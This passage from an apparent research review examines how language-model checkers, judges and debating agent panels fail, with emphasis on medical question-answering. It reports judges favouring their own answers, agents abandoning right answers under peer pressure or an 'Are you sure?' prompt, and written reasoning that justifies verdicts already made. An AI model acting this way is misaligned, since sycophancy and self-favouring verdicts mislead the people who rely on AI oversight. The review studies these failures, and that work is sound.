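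The figure was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study covers models from early 2025 or earlier, and it can't show what caused the similarity.

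Using more accurate models is still worthwhile. If two checkers' false acceptance rates fall from 20% to 10% while their correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. But the second checker then catches a smaller share of the first one's errors, accepting 55% of the false claims that the first accepts, up from 44%.

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which amounts to a judge that accepts whatever it would have said itself. The judge then overstates a model's accuracy by

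share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong.

Suppose a judge marks answers as correct when they match its own, and it is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model is wrong on 40, including 15 that the judge also gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on nine of those. The model gains nine points for these shared errors and loses five for correct answers that the judge rejects, so its score rises from 60 to 64. A stronger model might be wrong on only ten questions, share eight of those errors with the judge, and give the same wrong answer on five. It gains five points and loses 12, so its score falls from 90 to 83. Researchers found this pattern in real models, and the most inflated scores often went to weaker models from the judge's own company. In a debate, such a judge would accept errors from weaker agents and reject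 correct answers from stronger ones.

In a study by Goel and colleagues, nine language models judged written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

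Even a checker built differently may make the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two models that write no reasoning and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were given 84 of the items that one of them, Jev, had most confidently got wrong. These judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, they repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, against an expected 47.9%.

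Some of these errors may be disputable, since the human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's. The overlap was smaller on HealthBench, a test of chatbot replies to health questions, where the judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. Passing only the doubtful items to a second judge therefore saved money but added little accuracy. With Jev as the first judge and one of these three as the second, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable cutoff.

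### When models check each other's solutions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 open models and nine sets of problems to test the case Gorbett and colleagues left open, in which one model judges what another has written. They measured a verifier's gain by supposing that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier.

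Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier shares more of the solver's mistakes and accepts 50% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 13 points.

Verification helped most when models checked those from other families, less within their own family and least when they checked themselves. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The result for mixed families is more favourable here than in the study of fixed claims, but the two studies differ in their models, tasks and measures, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from judging written solutions.

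Verification helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. It helped less on questions that depend on factual knowledge, because a verifier that lacks the fact can't check the answer. Many medical claims are of this kind. If a model hasn't learned that nitrofurantoin fails in patients with weak kidneys, rereading the argument won't supply that fact.

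### Preference for one's own answers

A checker's errors overlap most with those of the checked when a model judges its own work. Older measurements often counted how many times a judge preferred its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models favour their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven gave them.

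| Judge | Positions gained by its own answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Its score for its own answer minus the others' average (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
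| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highest, at an average position of about 2.0. Its own ranking could therefore raise them by only about one position, and it raised them by nearly that much. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below their rivals', but higher than the other judges ranked them.

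How much this matters depends on how a system uses the verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers far higher, but scored them lower, than the others did, probably because it generally marks strictly. Its verdicts would favour its own answers in a system that picks the top-ranked answer, but not necessarily in one with a fixed pass mark, like MedCollab's.

The judges in the main test never saw the authors' names, so hiding the names does not remove the preference. Showing them reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on a subset of 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. In 200 simulated consultations, the preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

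Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians, so nobody knows whether a model or the seven other models ranked its answers more accurately. A model might rate its own answer highly because it has information the others lack. The result shows that a model rates its own medical answers differently than other models do, which is a good reason not to rely on its approval alone.

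Two other studies suggest that the preference comes from the content or style of the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of generated text, and the preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. But judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whoever had made them.

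*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that a judge found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable texts, self-preference measured 1.48 on a programming test and 1.03 on HealthBench (1 means no preference). Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the effect in medical answers, though not in code.

### Choosing a checker with different errors

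The surest improvement is a more accurate checker, because it reduces both parts of the false-agreement formula unless its errors are much more correlated. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same thing when they looked for false claims that two models had both accepted. A detector trained on both models' activations to recognise shared errors did worse than probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones. If no better checker exists, people can review the accepted claims that the models were least certain about. With one type of probe, 23.2% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10.2% of all accepted claims. Probes require access to the models' activations, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models.

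A checker can also use information the agent didn't have. A laboratory result, a dose calculator or an examination by a doctor doesn't depend on what language models learned in training. If a verifier looks up the woman's eGFR and compares it with the limit in a drug reference, it can reject nitrofurantoin even if every model on the panel rates it as suitable. Separate document collections, like those in BLUEmed, can also supply a missing fact, but giving copies of one model different roles adds no new source of information.

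The third remedy is to measure how well two checkers complement each other. This requires expert verdicts on a sample of claims from the intended use. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. If two checkers each have a false acceptance rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this probability is 8.8% / 31.2%, or 28%, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

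A sample of 300 wrong claims is large enough to separate the best pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' study from the worst, but not to detect the small average benefit of mixing model families. With that sample, a false-agreement rate of 9% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The sample also needs correct claims, because requiring both checkers to accept a claim increases false rejections. If each checker independently rejects 10% of correct claims, together they reject 19%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they reject 16.3%. Under this rule, checkers that make mistakes on different claims catch more false claims but also reject more correct ones.

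## Whether discussion among checkers adds information

Checkers that make the same mistakes gain little from voting, but they might still correct one another through discussion. A second round can raise a test score by bringing in something new, such as a passage that one checker overlooked or an inference that none of them had drawn. It can also raise the score by changing how much support the checkers require before they accept a claim, without making them better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

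### New information or a new threshold

Suppose a panel rates how well the evidence supports each claim and accepts claims rated 0.7 or higher. After a discussion, its ratings don't change, but it accepts claims rated 0.5 or higher. The verdict changes only for claims rated at least 0.5 but below 0.7. The table shows the result for two invented datasets, each with 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims.

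| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims rated 0.7 or higher | 60 | 80 |
| Supported claims rated between 0.5 and 0.7 | 25 | 6 |
| Unsupported claims rated 0.7 or higher | 4 | 9 |
| Unsupported claims rated between 0.5 and 0.7 | 7 | 22 |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 0.7 | 78.0% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | 87.0% | 77.5% |

With the lower threshold, the panel accepts 25 more supported claims and 7 more unsupported ones on dataset A. On dataset B, it accepts 6 more supported claims and 22 more unsupported ones. The panel has no new information about any claim on either dataset, but someone who tested it only on dataset A would conclude that discussion works.

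New information changes only the ratings of the claims it concerns. If one checker points out that the evidence comes from a trial in adults and the claim is about children, the rating of that claim falls and the others stay the same. Enough corrections of this kind can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. Moving a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other, so a fair test of discussion has to report both error rates, before and after.

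### Ji's panel on six benchmarks

Ji tried to separate the two effects with the panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents described earlier: a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The test used 1,950 items from six benchmarks, each split evenly between supported and unsupported items. VitaminC contains subtly edited facts from Wikipedia, and WiCE compares Wikipedia sentences with their sources. Composed joins four WiCE claims and counts the result as supported only if all four are. RAGTruth and HaluEval test for invented content in language models' answers, and SciFact contains scientific claims. Abstentions counted as errors.

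The table compares the panel with a single judge, GPT-5 mini. The last two columns show how the share of correctly judged claims changed, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | Panel | Difference | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
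| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically significant. The difference on Composed has no practical value, because the panel accepted only 3.8% of the fully supported texts and did about as well as random guessing.

Ji interprets the pattern as mostly a shift in threshold. The results on RAGTruth and WiCE fit this well, because the panel was stricter than GPT-5 mini on both, which helped on RAGTruth and hurt on WiCE. The other large differences fit less well. On VitaminC, the panel recognised many more supported claims and did almost as well on unsupported ones. On SciFact, it did worse on both kinds of claim. A shift in threshold can't cause that by itself, although more frequent abstention could.

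The main weakness of the study is that the panel and the single judge ran on different models, so the table can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of using GPT-5.5 Chat. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead, the panel's reported lead went from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth. The new figures are doubtful because they don't match the scores. The reasoning model scored 90.9% on VitaminC and 62.4% on RAGTruth, and subtracting those scores from the panel's scores in the table gives −5.6 and +3.4. The panel's largest apparent benefit, on VitaminC, disappears under both calculations when a stronger model judges alone. On RAGTruth, the panel does worse than that model by the reported figure but better by the recalculated one.

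The shifts in the last two columns depend on the same mismatched comparison. A cleaner test would have compared the panel's votes before and after the discussion, but Ji doesn't report one.

### What happened inside the panel

Several other measurements compare the panel only with itself, so the choice of single judge doesn't affect them. For example, to measure how much new content the second round contained, Ji converted the arguments into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated how far each second-round argument was from everything in round one. The median distance was 0.068, where zero means nothing new, so the agents mostly restated what they or their peers had already written.

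This measure of new content could miss a remark like "The trial excluded children," which can settle a verdict but barely changes the overall meaning of a long paragraph. Still, arguments with more new content were right less often, with a correlation of −0.21. Ji suggests that agents add more new material when a claim is difficult.

The effect of speaking order is stronger evidence of a shifting threshold. Panels that began with the skeptic leaned towards rejecting claims, and panels that began with the advocate leaned towards accepting them, even though the evidence was the same each time and the order has no bearing on whether a claim is true. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, though on the other benchmarks it varied by at most four points.

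One result favours discussion. On WiCE, agents were right on 83.6% of claims when they could read the previous round and 78.8% when they could not. Both conditions used the same model. But Ji gives no margin of error, and changing the speaking order alone moved accuracy on WiCE by 4.0 points.

The agents' stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.535 before the discussion and 0.606 after it, where 0.5 is chance. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Confidence would therefore give an aggregation rule little useful information for weighting the agents' verdicts.

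### Why the skeptic rarely decides

The advocate and the domain expert made nearly the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.858 across the six benchmarks. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with theirs, particularly on WiCE, where the correlation was 0.288 with the advocate and 0.405 with the expert. Asking an agent to look for faults therefore changed its verdicts more than calling it a domain expert did.

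The aggregation rules then make little use of the skeptic's independence, because the program checks for two matching votes before it checks for the skeptic's veto.

When the advocate and the expert tend to make the same errors, the skeptic has the deciding vote on fewer claims. If every agent answers yes or no, and the advocate and the expert are each wrong on 25% of claims with an error correlation of 0.858, both are wrong on 22.3% of claims and they disagree on only 5.3%. The skeptic then decides about one claim in 19. If their errors were independent, it would decide 37.5% of claims.

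Moving the veto to the front would give the skeptic more power, but the panel would then adopt each of its false rejections. That would not have helped with the panel's most persistent errors. Ji used a program to analyze the panel's failures and rewrite the role instructions, then tested the original prompts and seven alternatives on 120 new items. The panel was wrong on 49 items under all eight versions, and in 40 of those cases it had rejected a supported claim.

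The best set of prompts raised accuracy on these items from 53.3% to 59.2%, and a second sample showed a similar gain of five points. The first gain is not statistically significant after correction for the number of alternatives tested. It came from seven items on which the original panel abstained and the new one answered correctly. The best set also solved every item that any other alternative solved, so combining them would not have solved any more. The 120 items seem unusually hard, since the panel averaged about 74% on the six benchmarks, and the share of persistent errors may be lower on ordinary claims.

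All three agents read the same evidence, so these results can't show the effect of adding more. Pitre, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, with teams of three to seven open models that debated for up to five rounds. Giving the teams a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Going from three agents to seven did not reduce failures significantly, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Some of the improvement from search is unsurprising because the questions were designed to need documents, and a single agent with the same tool might have gained as much. But the comparison used the same questions with and without the tool, and evidence had a far larger effect than any change to the team.

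### Agents that give way

In a second round, an agent may also change its verdict because others disagree with it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debates with a control in which agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. Each team consisted of three copies of a small open model.

When an agent was about to change its answer, the researchers made it answer before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes in debates, compared with 22.3% in the control. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. Much of what these agents wrote after reading their peers therefore justified a decision they had already made. The decision could still be a good one, since a sound argument can persuade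 a reader immediately, but a verifier's written explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its verdict.

Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote among independent agents for two of the models. The gain for the third was too small to be conclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after the agents reconsidered their answers separately. Over twelve rounds, the effective number of votes among the three agents fell to roughly one.

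An agent's influence also depended on how the prompt described it. In all three models, a stated track record swayed other agents more than a professional title did. This is sensible if the record is genuine, because a title such as "cardiologist" doesn't make the underlying model more accurate. But a false record could make a wrong agent more persuasive. The same text also had a different influence when Batra and colleagues attributed it to the agent reading it instead of to a peer. Such cues matter in medical systems that give some agents senior roles.

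Agents may go along with a majority without losing the information behind their first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) decoded the internal activations of four models as agents began their second answer. Many agents that had given in still represented the fact on which their first answer depended. In Llama, this information was almost absent when the agent could see its earlier answer, but it appeared when the researchers hid that answer. Hiding the earlier answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Removing an agent's earlier answers to shorten the prompt could therefore make the agent much more likely to give in.

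Agents may be more open to peer pressure when a question has no answer options. When several peers all gave the same wrong answer, the 23 models tested by Hussain and Nielbo abandoned 22.8% of their right answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of their right answers to open-ended ones. They mostly switched to the group's answer. Doctors' questions usually come without options, so results from debates about exam questions may understate this risk.

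Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it, although the rate varied widely between models and tasks. Right minority answers also fared worse in larger groups. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues collected, a right minority answer lost in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% of those with seven, while the share in which it prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

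A language model also labelled the errors in 3,211 of the failed debates. Errors peaked in round two, when the agents first saw one another's answers. The model found agreement without proper checking in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but faulty reasoning in 35% of each. Only the instructions for labelling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, so part of the difference in unchecked agreement may come from the instructions.

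Confidence became less informative in these debates. On a scale of 0 to 100, it rose by 5.5 points on average when the final answer was right and by 10.5 when it was wrong. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8.7 points in the first round to 3.8 in the last. In Ji's panel, confidence became slightly more informative after discussion, but high confidence was not a good reason to accept an answer in either study.

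### Asking "Are you sure?"

A model may change its answer even when nobody proposes another one. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five GPT-4o agents answered general-knowledge and reasoning questions. On the questions where they disagreed, the agents changed 37.0% of their answers when asked to reconsider alone. The wording of the request also affected how often answers changed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate was 8.8% after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider.

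Samsel, Dharma and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on written clinical cases in *Too agreeable to be accurate?* After each diagnosis, they asked "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models replaced right diagnoses with wrong ones more often than the reverse, as Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) report in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*. A verifier that challenges every argument could lower accuracy in the same way without stating anything false. A challenge that names a specific fault, such as a test result that contradicts the diagnosis, at least gives the agent something to check.

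Models don't always give in to pressure. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressured models acting as doctors, and two of the models followed the guidelines in every encounter. But the pressure was always toward the wrong answer, so a model that never changed its mind would also do well. A checker in a deliberation has to accept good objections as well as resist bad ones.

### Discussions that corrected errors

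In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents that saw their peers' answers without the reasons corrected more errors than they introduced. The study tested only answers that agents had kept after reconsidering them on their own. Agents adopted a peer's answer in 29.3% of these cases, which produced 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 switches from one wrong answer to another. After adjustment for how many peers shared an agent's own answer, wrong agents switched to a right answer 33.1% of the time and right agents switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time.

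About half of the wrong agents had no peer whose right answer they could adopt. Accuracy also depended heavily on how many peers were right. In a separate experiment with constructed peer answers, accuracy was 5.6% when none of four peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. One right peer among three wrong ones therefore made little difference, although this is the case in which a majority vote most needs correcting.

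The corrections improved the group's answers no more than reconsidering alone did. Across 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right on 76.2% before any revision. It was right on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and also on 77.35% after they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens. The agents were copies of one older model and had only one round of discussion, so other teams might do better.

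In the debates collected by Pitre and colleagues, the balance between correcting wrong initial majorities and overturning right ones was more favourable on most tasks. The table shows how often each happened, calculated from their published shares.

| Questions | Initial majority right | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 41% | 42% | 12% |
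| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54% | 29% | 3% |
| MuSiQue (combining documents) | 21% | 21% | 8% |
| FinQA (financial calculations) | 37% | 20% | 5% |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 71% | 11% | 17% |

Some teams on HotpotQA and MuSiQue could search for documents, so these corrections include the effect of new evidence. On the moral questions, agents had little to look up, and debate overturned right majorities more often than it corrected wrong ones. Most of the initial majorities on these questions were right, so debate introduced considerably more errors than it fixed.

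The same calculation for MedQA gives the highest recovery rate, 61%, which Pitre and colleagues link to more evidence-based discussion. But it also implies that the initial majority was right on only 7% of these medical exam questions, far below chance with four or five options. Many agents on this test wrote out their reasoning without giving an answer. Most of the apparent corrections may therefore be first answers that the agents stated late or that the program failed to read.

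## What audits of medical deliberation have found

In MedAgentAudit, Zhu and colleagues looked for the step at which discussions among teams of medical agents go wrong, which can't be found by counting the answers a discussion corrects or spoils. They had a separate language model check the discussions for ten kinds of failure without interfering in them.

### Six systems and ten kinds of failure

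The audit covers six published systems:

- In ColaCare and MedAgents, several doctor agents analyse a case, another agent writes a synthesis of their views, and the doctors review it. They repeat this until all of them agree or they reach the round limit.
- In MAC, doctor agents discuss the case openly and a supervisor decides whether they have reached a consensus.
- In HealthcareAgent, one agent analyses the case and others review the analysis for ethical problems, emergency risks and medical errors.
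- MDAgents gives easy questions to a single agent and recruits a team for harder ones.
- In ReConcile, agents answer, read one another's explanations, revise and vote, with votes weighted by confidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested six systems on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets were text (MedQA, PubMedQA and the harder MedXpertQA) and three were images (PathVQA for pathology, VQA-RAD and SLAKE for radiology). They ran each system with four models for each type of question, which made 14,400 cases. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a "radiologist" and a "cardiologist" differed only in their instructions.

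The list of errors to look for came from 720 discussions of other questions. GPT-5.2 labeled the errors in these discussions, and two clinicians sorted the labels into ten types. Two clinicians then read 360 more discussions (330 according to the supplement) and found no other types.

| Failure | What the auditor flags | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | An agent contradicts the case description or describes something the image doesn't show | 16.63% |
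| Ignored input | An agent answers without using the image, or doesn't address the question | 4.59% |
| Unsuitable role | The system picks a specialty that doesn't fit the question or the type of image | 22.71% |
| Generic reasoning | An agent writes what a non-specialist could have written, or refuses to answer because of its title | 42.73% |
| Repetition | An agent adds no new evidence, check or objection | 98.42% |
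| Unresolved conflict | Agents have made incompatible claims about a finding, and the next agent sides with one without mentioning the other | 9.33% |
| Suppressed minority | The final decision or synthesis follows a wrong majority although a minority was right | 5.11% |
| Authority bias | An agent accepts a claim because of who made it or how technical it sounds | 28.76% |
| Neglected contradiction | An agent reports a consensus although the reasons behind it can't all be true | 5.48% |
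| Self-contradiction | The agent in charge reverses its earlier conclusion without new information | 18.53% |

A case counts as having a failure if the auditor flagged that failure at any step. Each percentage covers only the cases in which the auditor checked for that failure. The number of cases ranges from 12,451 for unsupported observations to 545 for self-contradiction, which requires a second round. Most of the cases not checked for unsupported observations are ones that MDAgents gave to a single agent.

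Some failures in the table are less serious than others. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents assigned the roles of radiologist, internist and surgeon, but not pathologist. The auditor flagged such choices in 78.69% of PathVQA cases, but a pathologist might not have added much, since the same model would have filled that role. The test for generic reasoning also penalises plain language, such as "a white spot" instead of "consolidation" on an X-ray.

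### Mistakes in the first reading

A discussion can go wrong before any agent has replied to another. In the pathology case described earlier, the imaginary surgical clamp stayed in the discussion, and the team unanimously chose the wrong answer.

The table shows how much the failure rates depend on the model and the type of question.

| Model and questions | Unsupported observation | Authority bias | Neglected contradiction | Suppressed minority |
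|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 1.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text | 3.3% | 13.9% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 13.6% | 34.0% | 14.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, images | 8.4% | 34.3% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 15.1% | 22.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4.6V, images | 33.8% | 64.4% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 58.0% | 56.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

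The overall rate of unsupported observations, 16.63%, is not typical of any of these models. GPT-5.2 teams made an unsupported observation in about 1% of text cases, while teams using the small Qwen3-VL-8B did so in more than half of image cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that unsupported observations often spread through a discussion. The pathology case fits this, but the auditor judged each analysis separately and did not trace claims between agents. Agents can also make the same mistake without copying it. In ReConcile, three agents first analyse each image without seeing one another's work. When all three ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, the auditor flagged 48% of these analyses on VQA-RAD. If the agents' mistakes were independent, at least one of the three analyses would be flagged in 86% of cases (1 − 0.52³). The actual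 figure was 70%, so the mistakes were concentrated on the same images before any discussion began. Some apparent spreading may therefore come from copies of one model misreading the same image.

The auditor also didn't check a model working alone, so the audit can't show whether teams make more unsupported observations than a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) makes a direct comparison, giving the same questions to one model and to teams that pool their answers, reflect on them or debate. The last agent in each team sees the source document as well as the others' answers. The paper's definition of hallucination is broader than the audit's because it includes contradictions within an agent's own reasoning, so the rates in the two studies would not be directly comparable.

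Like the audit, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, emphasizes unsupported claims. It calls them the dominant failure in agents' reasoning, and particularly dangerous because an agent may act on them. The survey recommends linking every statement about an image to a specific region of the image so that someone can check it. It also cites an experiment in which general-purpose models avoided hallucination 76.6% of the time and medical models only 51.3%, so switching to a medical model is not an obvious remedy.

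### Reviews that repeat the first view

A later agent could still catch a mistake in the first reading, but the auditor found that most reviews added nothing. In one case, the question was whether an ultrasound scan beforehand makes it easier to place a catheter in the jugular vein, a large vein in the neck. In a study of 240 patients who needed this catheter, the scan made no difference for the 188 whose vein visibly widened as they breathed, but it helped the other 52, so the reference answer is "maybe".

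Three MedAgents specialists, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, answered "yes" and emphasised the smaller group. The radiology agent reviewed the synthesis and agreed with it, repeating the comparison between the two groups and adding general remarks about guidelines and good practice. It did not mention that most patients had gained nothing from the scan, and the team's final answer was "yes".

However, repetition is not always a problem. The auditor flags an agent that agrees without citing specific evidence, even if the answer is right and there is nothing useful to add. The 98.42% figure is also high because most cases contain several reviews. The auditor flagged 86.89% of individual contributions, and at that rate, three independent contributions would include at least one repetition 99.8% of the time. The 86.89% figure is a better guide to how agents review one another. It fits what Ji found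 outside medicine, where agents mostly restated earlier arguments in the second round.

The repetition rate for individual contributions was lowest in HealthcareAgent, at 69.69%, compared with 95.83% in ColaCare. Giving each reviewer a separate task, as HealthcareAgent does, may therefore reduce repetition. But a reviewer looking for ethical problems can say something new without checking the diagnosis.

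A review can also correct an answer. One question was whether it is harder to insert a breathing tube in a helicopter. A ReConcile agent first answered "no" because the success rates did not differ significantly. In its review, it noted that 30 attempts may be too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus, and that speed matters as well as placement. It then switched to the correct answer, "yes".

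When agents do make incompatible claims, a reviewer may overlook the conflict because their answers match. In one case, three ColaCare doctor agents chose the same wrong answer to a question about an asymmetric skull. Two interpreted a particular sign as showing that a bone had rotated to the right, while the third interpreted it as showing rotation to the left. One of the agents then wrote in its review that all the analyses supported the answer.

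### Counting votes and trusting titles

After the reviews, an agent has to combine several opinions into one answer. In one VQA-RAD case, a MedAgents team running on GLM-4.6V was asked whether a patient's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The radiology agent said they were, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The synthesizing agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but it chose "normal" because two of the three agents had. The auditor recorded a suppressed minority because the radiology agent was right.

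Another case concerned an infant who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting baby food. The question was which enzyme the child lacked. Pediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents, all running on Qwen3-8B, diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process one of the sugars in lactose, arguing that baby food had introduced lactose into the diet. But milk also contains lactose, so a child with galactosemia would have become ill soon after the first feeds. Illness that begins with baby food better fits hereditary fructose intolerance, the correct diagnosis. The synthesizing agent did not check the timing. It wrote that all three specialists agreed, with neonatology adding further support, and kept the wrong diagnosis.

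The auditor and all three clinicians who reviewed the second case labeled it authority bias. The label is debatable, because the agents did not disagree with one another, and an agent that ignored the titles would still have counted three votes for galactosemia. In the first case, trusting the radiologist's title would have produced the right answer but would have counted as authority bias under the auditor's criteria. In both cases, the synthesizing agent needed to go back to the image or the case description instead of relying on titles or votes.

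A synthesis can also hide contradictions between agents' reasons. Three specialist agents in MedAgents gave the same answer to a question about which lymph nodes count as distant in oesophageal cancer, but they relied on incompatible rules. The synthesizing agent attributed the differences to terminology, and the shared answer was wrong.

The rate of authority bias was 44.5% on image questions and 13.9% on text questions. Part of this gap may arise because, on image questions, the auditor also flags an agent that accepts a description of an image without showing that it has looked at the image. A correct synthesis that only summarises the radiologist's findings can therefore be flagged.

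Zhu and colleagues don't report how often flagged discussions ended in wrong answers compared with unflagged ones. Systems with more authority bias were not always less accurate. MedAgents showed authority bias in 49.4% of cases, the highest rate, and answered 73.3% of all questions correctly. HealthcareAgent had the lowest rate, 10.6%, and answered 70.2% correctly. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that authority bias is harmless.

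The 5.11% for suppressed minorities also understates the risk that a correct minority will be suppressed, because it is a share of all audited cases, including those in which every agent agreed. The rate among cases with a correct minority must be higher, but the audit doesn't include a count of those cases.

### Whether later rounds make things worse

Zhu and colleagues report that authority bias strengthens from round to round. The table shows how often the auditor flagged syntheses in each round. Nearly all of these syntheses came from ColaCare and MedAgents.

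| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntheses | 4,802 | 310 | 96 |
| Authority bias | 35.30% | 63.23% | 68.75% |
| Neglected contradiction | 3.39% | 53.23% | 69.79% |
| Suppressed minority | 3.75% | 17.42% | 18.75% |

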